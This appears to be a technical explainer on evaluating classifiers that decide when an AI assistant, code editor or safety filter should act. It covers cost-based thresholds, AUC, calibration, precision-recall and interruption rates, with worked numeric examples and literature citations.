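# AUC, expected calibration error and Brier score for classifiers that decide when an AI system should act

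## How a probability becomes a decision to act

Some AI systems run continuously and must decide many times an hour whether to act. A desktop assistant can offer help or leave its user alone. A safety filter can stop a request or let it through, and a monitoring system can raise an alert or hand a task over to a person. In a common design, a classifier called the trigger estimates the probability that the system should act, and the system acts if that probability reaches a fixed cut-off, called the threshold.

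Three metrics are commonly used to evaluate a classifier that decides when to act. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the scores rank moments that call for action above moments that do not. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, reflects both ranking and calibration. A classifier can do well on one metric and badly on another, and how much that matters depends on what the system does with the probability.

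### Systems that choose between acting and silence

In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a trigger for an assistant that follows file edits, application switches and browser visits on a user's desktop. After each event, a small model estimates the probability that help is warranted. If the probability is 0.5 or above, the system calls a large language model to write a suggestion; otherwise it does nothing. Each check has to use little compute because the system runs so many. An earlier demonstration program ran a check every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and each check used a language model to process the user's activity history, even when it led to no suggestion.

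Code editors must make the same choice far more often. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit in the Cursor editor, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Often the code so far does not contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do, and showing a wrong guess distracts them.

When a safety filter acts, it interferes with the user's request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that look for requests touching on dangerous biology. When one fires, the request goes to a model with less biological capability. Because misuse could be catastrophic, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's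 testing. At launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards across all topics triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

### Cases, labels and errors

A decision opportunity is one moment or case when the system either acts or stays silent. Somebody has to decide what counts as one. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, lists several options: fixed slices of time, changes of event, stages of a task and windows in which the user would accept an interruption. It recommends that evaluators fix the complete stream of opportunities in advance. A test set containing only moments when the system should help can't be used to measure how often it would have acted when it should have stayed silent.

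A positive case is a decision opportunity that the reference label marks as calling for action, and the base rate is the share of opportunities that are positive cases. Both depend on the labelling. In the test data that Liu and colleagues used, about 24% of events require an offer of help. An empty suggestion is acceptable for about 51%, including the roughly 14% of all events for which every possible suggestion is wrong. The base rate is therefore about 24% if an evaluator counts only the events that require help, 49% if they count every event at which silence would be unacceptable, and 86% if they count every event at which some offer would be tolerable. Tang and colleagues ask evaluators to report the base rate before anything else, since a system that never acts can score high accuracy on a stream with few positive cases.

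Each opportunity ends in one of four ways:

| | Positive case | Negative case |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System stays silent | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four ratios of these counts recur in the literature, though two of them are the same thing under different names:

- True positive rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive cases on which the system acts.
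- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of negative cases on which the system acts.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of actions that were called for.

Recall and precision can lie very far apart. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the language model Qwen3-8B, left to decide for itself when to propose a task, reached 99% recall with 15% precision. It missed almost nothing, and most of what it offered was unwanted. With the separate trigger in front of it, and a list of relevant files and pages to work from, precision rose to 57% and recall stayed at 97%. (A judge model scored the suggestions themselves, so part of that gain comes from better content and not from better timing.)

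### The cost-based threshold

Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Where to stop depends on what each error costs.

Suppose that a needless action costs C_FP, a missed one costs C_FN, and a correct decision costs nothing. At an opportunity with probability p of being a positive case, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as silence when

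(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

and solving for p gives the rule:

**act when p ≥ c, where c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

With equal costs, c is 0.5. If a miss costs nine times as much as a needless action, c falls to 0.1, and at ninety-nine times it falls to 0.01. If a needless action costs three times as much as a miss, c rises to 0.75. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so both can be measured in minutes, dollars or some measure of annoyance. When few cases call for action, high values of p will be rare, but c stays the same because it does not depend on the base rate.

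Jackson and colleagues work backwards from a threshold to rewards that produce it. Suppose the editor should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Training can then use a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward of showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.25. A rejected suggestion loses 0.25, and withholding one that the programmer would have accepted forgoes 0.75. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account. Jackson and colleagues mention that GitHub Copilot was found in 2022 to skip suggestions scoring below 15%. If that score is a probability of acceptance, which is their guess, Copilot's threshold treats losing a good suggestion as nearly six times as bad as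 showing an unwanted one, compared with three times at a 25% threshold.

The rule reached interface design in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, presented LookOut, a scheduling helper for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of the four outcomes. Write A for acting, G for the user having the goal, and ¬ for "not". The expected utility of acting is then a straight line in p running from u(A,¬G) to u(A,G), and that of not acting is a line from u(¬A,¬G) to u(¬A,G). The lines cross at a probability that Horvitz called p*, above which acting is better. Setting them equal gives

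p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]).

This is the same formula as before. C_FP is the utility lost by acting when the person did not want it, and C_FN is the utility lost by not acting when the person did. Both losses are measured relative to the correct choice in the same situation, so the formula applies even if correct decisions also lose some utility.

Two years later, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the equivalent rule for machine learning in general, using a table of costs instead of utilities. He pointed out that a two-by-two cost table has only one degree of freedom for making decisions, the threshold. He also stressed that it can be right to act as if the less probable class were true, which people tend to resist. For example, a bank may sensibly decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.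 Anthropic's biology classifiers follow the same logic and have a deliberate safety margin, within which they block requests that are very likely benign.

Weighing forecasts this way predates both Horvitz and Elkan. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) takes its cost model from a 1922 paper by Ångström. It scales the two costs to add up to one, so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The best threshold for a calibrated model is then c. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, corresponds to c = 0.5, so anyone who picks a trigger by its accuracy assumes, even if unintentionally, that both errors are equally bad.

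### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation treats p as a true probability, so about 30% of the opportunities that score 0.3 must turn out to be positive cases. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. If only 3% of those opportunities are positive, a threshold of 0.1 makes the system act when it should have stayed silent, even if the costs were worked out carefully. Liu and colleagues support the desktop assistant's threshold of 0.5 with evidence that the quality of suggestions changes little between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a reasonable engineering check. Under the cost rule, though, a threshold of 0.5 would also imply that a needless interruption is exactly as bad as a missed chance to help, but only if the scores were calibrated.

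A single threshold also requires costs that are the same in every case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses the bank x dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, since it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the formula tells the bank to refuse a payment once the probability of fraud reaches (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x). This threshold falls as the payment grows, from about 0.40 for $10 to about 0.15 for $100 and below 0.04 for $1,000. In 2001 Elkan wrote that research on costs that vary by case was only just beginning. Today the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, includes a worked example of fraud detection in which the cost depends on the amount.

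For assistants, the threshold varies mostly with the user's state. Horvitz noted that an unwanted offer does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and less harm on a large screen where it covers nothing important, which lowers it. A user in a hurry loses more from a missed offer, which also lowers the threshold. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to GitHub Copilot, measuring harm and benefit in time. The programmer spends time checking each suggestion shown, plus any time waiting for it. An accepted suggestion saves the time to write the code by hand, minus the time to edit it. The threshold is the time spent divided by the time saved, so if checking takes 5 seconds and acceptance saves 20, the editor should show the suggestion when the chance of acceptance is at least 0.25.

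All of these times vary between suggestions and proved hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variance, so they instead applied a cautious fixed threshold to the probability of acceptance alone. Using records from 535 programmers, they found that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions it showed, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of those hidden. So a fixed threshold can be useful even when the threshold should in theory vary, provided it is low enough to hide only suggestions that programmers are very likely to reject.

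The rule also assumes that there are only two options. LookOut had a third, which was to ask the user. A question is less annoying than an unwanted action and less helpful than a wanted one, so it tends to be best at middling probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a needless action, 4 for a miss, and, for a question, 0.2 if the user wants nothing and 0.5 if the user wants help. If the system can't ask, it should act when the probability is at least 0.2. If it can, it should stay silent below about 0.05, ask between there and about 0.62, and act without asking only above that.

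A system that stays silent now can keep observing and act later. Tang and colleagues include this option in the value of staying silent, and they show that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is not guaranteed to be optimal. Two moments with the same p can differ in how good the available suggestion is, or in how much damage a wrong action would do. If a team can investigate only fifty alerts a day, for example, the decisions are no longer independent, and the cut-off depends on the team's capacity rather than on how harmful each kind of error is.

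### Three questions about a trigger

Evaluating a trigger involves three separate questions: whether it ranks cases well, whether its probabilities are right, and whether the resulting actions do more good than harm. Medical statisticians call these discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) distinguishes five domains of performance and argues for concentrating on these three. *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in oncology, concludes that a model with a high AUC, poor calibration and no net benefit over existing practice is not ready for use in the clinic.

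An invented example makes it possible to keep the questions apart. Take 10,000 decision opportunities, roughly a working week for an assistant that checks 240 times an hour. Of these, 200 are positive cases, so the base rate is 2%. Two triggers, A and B, sort the opportunities into the same three groups but attach different scores to them:

| Opportunities | Positive cases | Share positive | Trigger A's score | Trigger B's score |
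|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,800 | 44 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.721 |
| 200 | 106 | 53% | 0.53 | 0.982 |

In every group, trigger A's score equals the share of cases that are positive. Trigger B ranks the groups in the same order, but its scores are far too high, as happens when developers train a classifier on data with an artificially large share of positive cases. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless action, the threshold for acting is 0.1. With that threshold, the system acts on 200 opportunities if it uses trigger A and on all 10,000 if it uses trigger B.

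## AUC: how well the scores rank the cases

The ROC curve shows how well a trigger ranks cases across all thresholds, and AUC summarizes the curve in one number. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". The name dates from the Second World War, when such graphs were used to assess how accurately radio operators told real radar signals from noise, according to the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification*.

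### From thresholds to a curve

To draw the curve for trigger A, start with a threshold so high that the system never acts, then lower it step by step. At each step, plot the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Trigger A produces only three different scores, so its curve has four points:

| Threshold | System acts on | True positives | False positives | True positive rate | False positive rate |
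|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 200 | 106 | 94 | 0.53 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 156 | 1,044 | 0.78 | 0.107 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines join the points. No case scores between 0.05 and 0.53, so the cost-based threshold of 0.1 leads to the same actions as a threshold of 0.53. Random scores would on average give a diagonal line and an AUC of 0.5. If every positive case outscored every negative one, AUC would be 1.

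### Counting pairs

AUC can also be defined without a graph, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists. The calculation compares every positive case with every negative case. Each pair counts as 1 if the positive case scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 otherwise, and AUC is the average over all pairs. Statisticians already knew this average as the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney statistic.

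Trigger A's 200 positive and 9,800 negative cases form 1,960,000 pairs:

| Positive cases | Negatives scoring lower | Negatives tied | Negatives scoring higher | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 at 0.53 | 9,706 | 94 | 0 | 106 × (9,706 + 47) = 1,033,818 |
| 50 at 0.05 | 8,756 | 950 | 94 | 50 × (8,756 + 475) = 461,550 |
| 44 at 0.005 | 0 | 8,756 | 1,044 | 44 × 4,378 = 192,632 |

The points add up to 1,688,000, so the AUC is 1,688,000 / 1,960,000 = 0.861. Trigger B ranks the cases in the same order, so each pair gets the same points and its AUC is also 0.861.

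### Why calibration and the base rate do not affect AUC

Triggers A and B illustrate a general rule that AUC stays the same when a strictly increasing function, one that always gives a higher output for a higher input, is applied to every score. Such a function preserves the order of unequal scores and keeps equal scores equal, so every pair gets the same points as before. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists this among the properties that made AUC so popular. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth can change AUC because rounding is not strictly increasing and creates new ties.

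The base rate drops out as well. Write S⁺ for the score of a random positive case and S⁻ for that of a random negative case. Then

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

AUC depends on how scores are distributed among positive cases and among negative cases, but not on how many cases of each there are. If every positive case in the running example occurred 49 times, there would be 9,800 positive cases and the base rate would be 50%. The number of pairs and the number of points would both be 49 times as large, so AUC would still be 0.861.

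Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They created three classifiers of different quality and tested each on 10,000 cases, with 99, 9 or 1 negative cases for every positive case. Over 1,000 runs of each combination, each classifier's median AUC stayed constant across the three ratios, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, changed drastically.

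Richardson and colleagues kept the score distributions within each class fixed, but a real change in the base rate may shift them. If an assistant's users take on harder work, more moments will call for help, and the new positive cases may be easier or harder to recognise than the old ones, which can raise or lower AUC.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to check whether the probabilities are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but doctors who relied on the reduced probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Trigger B's probabilities are too high rather than too low, and its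 AUC doesn't reflect that error either.

A classifier can also have a good AUC and a bad threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied safety filters that read a language model's internal activations. They set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the filter. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, and a check based on AUC would have raised no alarm in any comparison. If an update raises all scores by a similar amount, it preserves their order but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold. In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim brought the false positive rate back to its target by resetting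 the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which required no new labels.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a similar shift in a language model that decides when to join a group conversation. They fine-tuned it on data in which half the cases called for speaking, compared with about 13% in the test data. Its macro-F1, a measure of correct decisions averaged over speaking and staying silent, fell from 0.536 to 0.357. Its AUC was 0.637 before fine-tuning and 0.66 after. The 95% interval for the later figure runs from 0.58 to 0.74, so they could have missed a moderate change in the ranking.

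The costs of errors are missing too. Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that AUC describes only the potential to discriminate, and that the real mix of cases and the relative costs of errors are separate matters. For the same reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* rejects the idea of a minimum AUC above which a model counts as useful. (The statistician David Hand has argued that AUC does imply costs, but different ones for each classifier.)

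*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) goes further and argues that the two rates on the ROC curve are irrelevant to choosing a treatment. The true positive rate is the chance of a high score given that the patient is ill, whereas a doctor knows the score and needs the chance of illness. This is a fair objection to basing decisions on the curve alone. But anyone who also knows the base rate and the harm done by each kind of error can calculate the expected harm at each point on the curve, so the rates are relevant to the decision.

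AUC also gives equal weight to mistakes anywhere in the ranking. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if no scores tie, swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are. It also shows that AUC equals one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive case's score in turn. For trigger A, counting ties as half, that average is 0.139, and the 44 positive cases in the lowest group account for 0.122 of it. So most of trigger A's shortfall from a perfect AUC comes from positive cases that the system could catch only by acting at every opportunity.

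Two triggers can therefore have the same AUC but perform differently at the false positive rates that matter. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers whose ROC curves cross. One was better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones, but AUC did not distinguish them. They suggest measuring the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 0.1. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* objects that this partial area loses the simple interpretation as a probability, and that the limit is not based on the consequences of decisions. Plotting both curves shows where they cross without requiring a limit.

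### Ties and coarse scores

In trigger A, 23% of all pairs tie, so its AUC would range from 0.748 if ties counted as zero to 0.974 if they counted as a full point. Even with the usual half point for ties, coarse scales tend to lower AUC slightly. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an AUC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911.

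The extreme case is a language model that answers only yes or no. Its ROC curve has a single point between the corners. A pair earns a full point if the positive case gets a yes and the negative case a no, and half a point if both get the same answer. Writing TPR and FPR for the two rates, the average is

AUC = TPR × (1 − FPR) + ½ [TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)] = ½ (TPR + 1 − FPR).

If developers kept only trigger A's yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.1, its AUC would fall from 0.861 to 0.760, although the system would act at the same moments. An evaluator who compares the AUCs of a yes-or-no trigger and one that gives probabilities is therefore partly comparing output formats.

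Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derived this formula and showed that AUC becomes TPR × (1 − FPR) if ties count as zero instead of half. On his example data, this lowers AUC from 0.604 to 0.364, which looks worse than chance. Most software counts ties as half, but he found that two commands in the statistics program Stata gave these two answers for the same data. He also pointed out that the straight lines on the graph suggest thresholds that don't exist. A system could reach the points on a line only by acting at random on some of the tied cases.

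The confidence scores that language models write out as numbers are often nearly as coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on judging whether short texts were positive or negative in tone. The model gave only eight different confidence values across the dataset, and more than half the time it gave 95%. The paper also compared five ways of obtaining confidence by the area under a different curve, which plots accuracy against the share of cases the classifier declines to answer. Asking the model four times and counting how often its answers agreed ranked first when the curve's points were joined by straight lines and last when they were joined by steps.

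A model that gives few distinct scores also leaves few thresholds to choose from. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine language models on three datasets and found that stated confidence often ranked cases well but had only 1 to 13 distinct levels. Recalibration with an increasing function can't add levels, because tied cases stay tied. Token probabilities can add them, if they are available. Merdjanovska and colleagues used them to average over the digits that Qwen3-32B might have written, which raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. The classifier then had to decline 28% of cases, instead of 40%, to reach 98% accuracy.

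Sun and colleagues also warn that a model's stated confidence can refer to its answer rather than to the positive class. A model that answers "no" with 95% confidence gives the positive class a probability of 5%. An evaluator who calculates AUC directly from the stated confidence would wrongly rank that case above a "yes" at 55%.

### How many positive cases a test needs

An AUC from a test set is an estimate, and when few cases call for action, its precision depends mostly on the number of positive cases. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With θ for the AUC, m for the number of positive cases and n for the number of negative cases,

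SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (m × n) ).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positive cases both outscore one random negative case, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive case outscores two random negative cases. If the scores follow exponential distributions, Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ). Hanley and McNeil found that other plausible distributions gave similar standard errors. At an AUC of 0.861, Q₁ is about 0.756 and Q₂ about 0.797, which gives:

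| Positive cases | Negative cases | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 0.053 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 98,000 | 0.053 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 200 | 9,800 | 0.017 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.012 | 0.84 to 0.88 |

Having a hundred times as many negative cases barely changes the standard error, because for large n the formula approaches √((Q₂ − θ²) / m), where the only sample size is m, the number of positive cases. A test with 500 cases of each kind is therefore more precise than one ten times as large with 200 positive and 9,800 negative cases. Since AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, an evaluator who has found enough positive cases can save labour by using only a random sample of the negative ones.

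Comparing two triggers takes more data than many evaluators collect. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each trigger needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900. That assumes a separate test set for each trigger; running both on the same cases takes fewer. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Twenty positive cases from one afternoon's work have much in common, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

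Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap. They draw new test sets at random from the original one, with repetition, and see how much AUC varies. If the original set has very few positive cases, some new sets contain none, and their AUC is undefined. With three positive cases, this happens about 5% of the time. *Intention Collapse* (2026), which tests whether classifiers can read information from language models' activations, reports no interval where this occurs. For one AUC of 0.57, it reports an interval from 0.37 to 0.79, so the classifier could be worse than chance or fairly good.

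### Which negative cases are in the test set

Adding easy negative cases raises AUC. If the assistant in the running example is also left on while its user is at lunch, this might add 9,800 negative cases, all of which trigger A scores at 0.001. Every positive case scores higher than these, so each of the 1,960,000 new pairs counts as a full point. AUC rises to 3,648,000 / 3,920,000 = 0.931, although the trigger is no more accurate about when to interrupt someone at work. AUC drops to 0.62 if the evaluator instead keeps all the positive cases but only the hard negatives, the 1,044 that scored 0.05 or more.

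The same thing happens less visibly when a test set mixes several kinds of case. The overall AUC is then a weighted average of the AUC on pairs of the same kind and the AUC on pairs of different kinds. If positive cases are mostly of one kind and negative cases mostly of another, a classifier can get a high AUC just by recognising which kind each case is.

Mendi and Bent faced this problem in *Why2Speak*. Their data came from *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to generate about 16,000 group conversations between an AI agent and two to six speakers. At each turn, a label records whether the agent should speak or stay silent. The conversations cover five types of intervention, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept.

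Mendi and Bent investigated whether Qwen3-8B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, reaches its decision before the reasoning starts. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's final decision from its internal activations, and measured the probes' AUC. A positive case is a moment when the model decided to speak, whether or not it should have.

Many of the silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue, while those that called for intervention came from reconstructed scenarios. A probe could therefore do well on a mixed test set by distinguishing the two sources. Mendi and Bent repeated the test within single families of similar conversations, using 196 cases. The probe's AUC before reasoning fell to 0.664, close to the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The difference is smaller than the variation between random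 splits of the data. They conclude that the mixed set exaggerated how much of the decision was present before reasoning, but they don't report the probe's AUC on that set, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The stricter test could still detect a decision once the model had made one. AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. For a version of the model trained to answer without reasoning, AUC was 0.997 from the start. But the low AUC before reasoning holds only for the short, reconstructed conversations. In full conversations, the probe did somewhat better than the text alone before any reasoning.

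Computing AUC only from comparable cases can leave an evaluator with too few of them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models can detect that they are being evaluated, takes its examples of real use from several model families and applies a statistical correction for the mixture. For all six judge models, the corrected AUC was close to the AUC computed only from examples of the same family.

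## Precision and recall when few cases call for action

A trigger with a high AUC can still cause mostly needless interventions. If the system acts on trigger A's top two groups, it intervenes 1,200 times, with only 156 of those interventions needed. Precision is therefore 156 / 1,200 = 0.13, although the AUC is 0.861. Unlike AUC, precision depends on the base rate, and only 2% of opportunities in this example are positive cases.

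### How the base rate affects precision

Write π for the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an opportunity is a positive case, given that the system acts:

**precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].**

At a threshold of 0.05, trigger A has a true positive rate of 0.78 and a false positive rate of 0.1065. True positives make up 0.02 × 0.78 = 1.56% of all opportunities, and false positives make up 0.98 × 0.1065 = 10.44%. The system therefore acts at 12% of opportunities, and its precision is 1.56 / 12 = 0.13.

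The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π).

The system is 7.3 times as likely to act at a positive case as at a negative one, but there are 49 negative cases for every positive one. It therefore takes about 6.7 needless actions for every needed one (49 / 7.3). For half of its actions to be needed, it would have to be 49 times as likely to act at a positive case, which at a recall of 0.78 requires a false positive rate no higher than 1.6%. At a base rate of 50%, the current ratio of 7.3 between recall and the false positive rate would give a precision of 0.88.

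### Average precision

A precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall as the threshold falls. Average precision summarizes the curve by weighting the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026), which uses it as the main metric for rare classes, gives the formula

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ,

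where Rₖ and Pₖ are recall and precision at the k-th threshold. For trigger A, the sum has three terms. The last column keeps the score distributions within each class and changes only the base rate:

| Threshold | Recall | Recall gained | Precision, base rate 2% | Precision, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.982 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.880 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.500 |
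| **Average precision** | | | **0.318** | **0.851** |

AUC is 0.861 in both situations. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example with 100 positive cases. Raising the number of negative cases there from 100 to 1,900 cuts average precision from 0.918 to 0.463 but leaves AUC at 0.934.

Average precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate, because random scores would achieve an average precision roughly equal to it. Trigger A's 0.318 at a base rate of 2% is 16 times the random level, while 0.851 at a base rate of 50% is only 1.7 times. In the desktop-assistant data of Liu and colleagues, the base rate is about 24%, 49% or 86%, depending on which events are labelled positive, so random guessing could achieve an average precision of about 0.86. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that when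 positive cases dominate a test set, even a score of 0.90 can correspond to random predictions.

Even at a low base rate, a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1.0, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, points out. Negative cases lower the score only when they outrank positive ones. The 9,800 easy negative cases from the user's lunch break raised trigger A's AUC to 0.931 but left its average precision at 0.318, because none of them outranks a positive case. An evaluator therefore can't inflate average precision by adding easy negative cases.

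The calculation method can also change the result. Davis and Goadrich (2006) showed in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve usually overstate performance. As the system acts on more cases, false positives add to the denominator of precision, so precision falls along a curve below the straight line. In their most extreme example, with 433 positive and 56,164 negative cases, a classifier has one known point at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. The correct area is 0.031, but straight lines give 0.50. For trigger A, the stepwise formula gives 0.318, the correct curve 0.345 and straight lines 0.380. Comparing two triggers requires using the same method for both.

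### False interventions per hour

Tang and colleagues recommend a measure with time in the denominator:

**false interventions per hour = needless interventions / hours observed.**

If a system checks at a steady rate, this equals checks per hour × (1 − π) × FPR. At 240 checks an hour, trigger A's 10,000 opportunities take about 41.7 hours:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Needless interventions per hour | Needed interventions per hour |
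|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.7% | 25.1 | 3.7 |

With the lower threshold, the user gets a needless offer every two and a half minutes on average. Each offer takes the user's attention, but the user never notices the thousands of times the assistant correctly stays silent, which keep the false positive rate low. Even a 1% false positive rate means about 18 needless interruptions in an eight-hour day. At the same false positive rate, an assistant that checks every 15 seconds interrupts four times as often as one that checks every minute.

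Precision doesn't capture this burden either. A system that makes one needed and one needless offer a week has the same precision as one that makes ten of each an hour. Idle time dilutes the hourly rate. Doubling the observed hours by adding time when the computer is idle would halve trigger A's rate without preventing any interruptions, so the rate should count only hours when the user is working. The average also hides bursts, since a trigger that is wrong at one check will often be wrong at the next few. Tang and colleagues also suggest measuring the burden on users more directly, for example by how long they take to return to their main task.

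### The case for precision-recall curves

Many researchers conclude that precision-recall curves should replace ROC curves when positive cases are rare. Davis and Goadrich argued in 2006 that ROC curves can look too optimistic on such data. They compared two cancer-detection algorithms whose ROC curves both looked close to ideal, but the precision-recall curves showed that both had much room for improvement and that one was clearly better.

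Davis and Goadrich also proved that ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information on a fixed test set, except at zero recall. Each point on one curve matches a point on the other with the same four counts of correct and incorrect decisions. If one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa. Comparing two classifiers by area can therefore give different winners for the two kinds of curve only when the classifiers' curves cross.

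They constructed such a case with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. The first classifier ranks just over half of the positive cases very high and the rest poorly. The second ranks few at the very top but does better overall:

| | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Second classifier | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The first is the better choice for someone who can look at only a dozen cases, even though its AUC is lower. Such disagreements also occur on real data. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting connections in networks, found that the two areas often ranked the methods quite differently when negative cases outnumbered positive ones ten to one.

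*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates the argument about false positives with a simulated ROC curve. At one point on the curve, a classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positive cases at a false positive rate of 16%. If the number of negative cases rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the point on the curve stays the same, but false positives rise from 160 to 1,600 and precision falls from 76% to 24%.

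They then tested five tools for finding genes for microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules, on data from a worm genome with 111 positive and 13,444 negative cases. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and nearly twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. Both areas are far above the 0.008 expected from random guessing, but a biologist who tested only the top candidates would probably have done better with MiRFinder.

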